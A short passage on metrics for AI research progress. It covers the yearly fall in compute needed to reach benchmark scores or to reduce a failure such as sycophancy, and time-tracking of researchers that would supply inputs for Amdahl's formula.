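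Another proposed metric is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. It has no obvious counterpart for safety as a whole, because there is no agreed score at which a model is safe enough. Researchers could calculate a counterpart for a single measured failure, such as the yearly fall in the compute needed to bring sycophancy below a set level.

Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to track how researchers divide their time among activities, mainly to measure automation and oversight. If companies reported this data separately for alignment and capabilities teams, and had records from before researchers used AI, the data would also provide the time shares required for Amdahl's formula.
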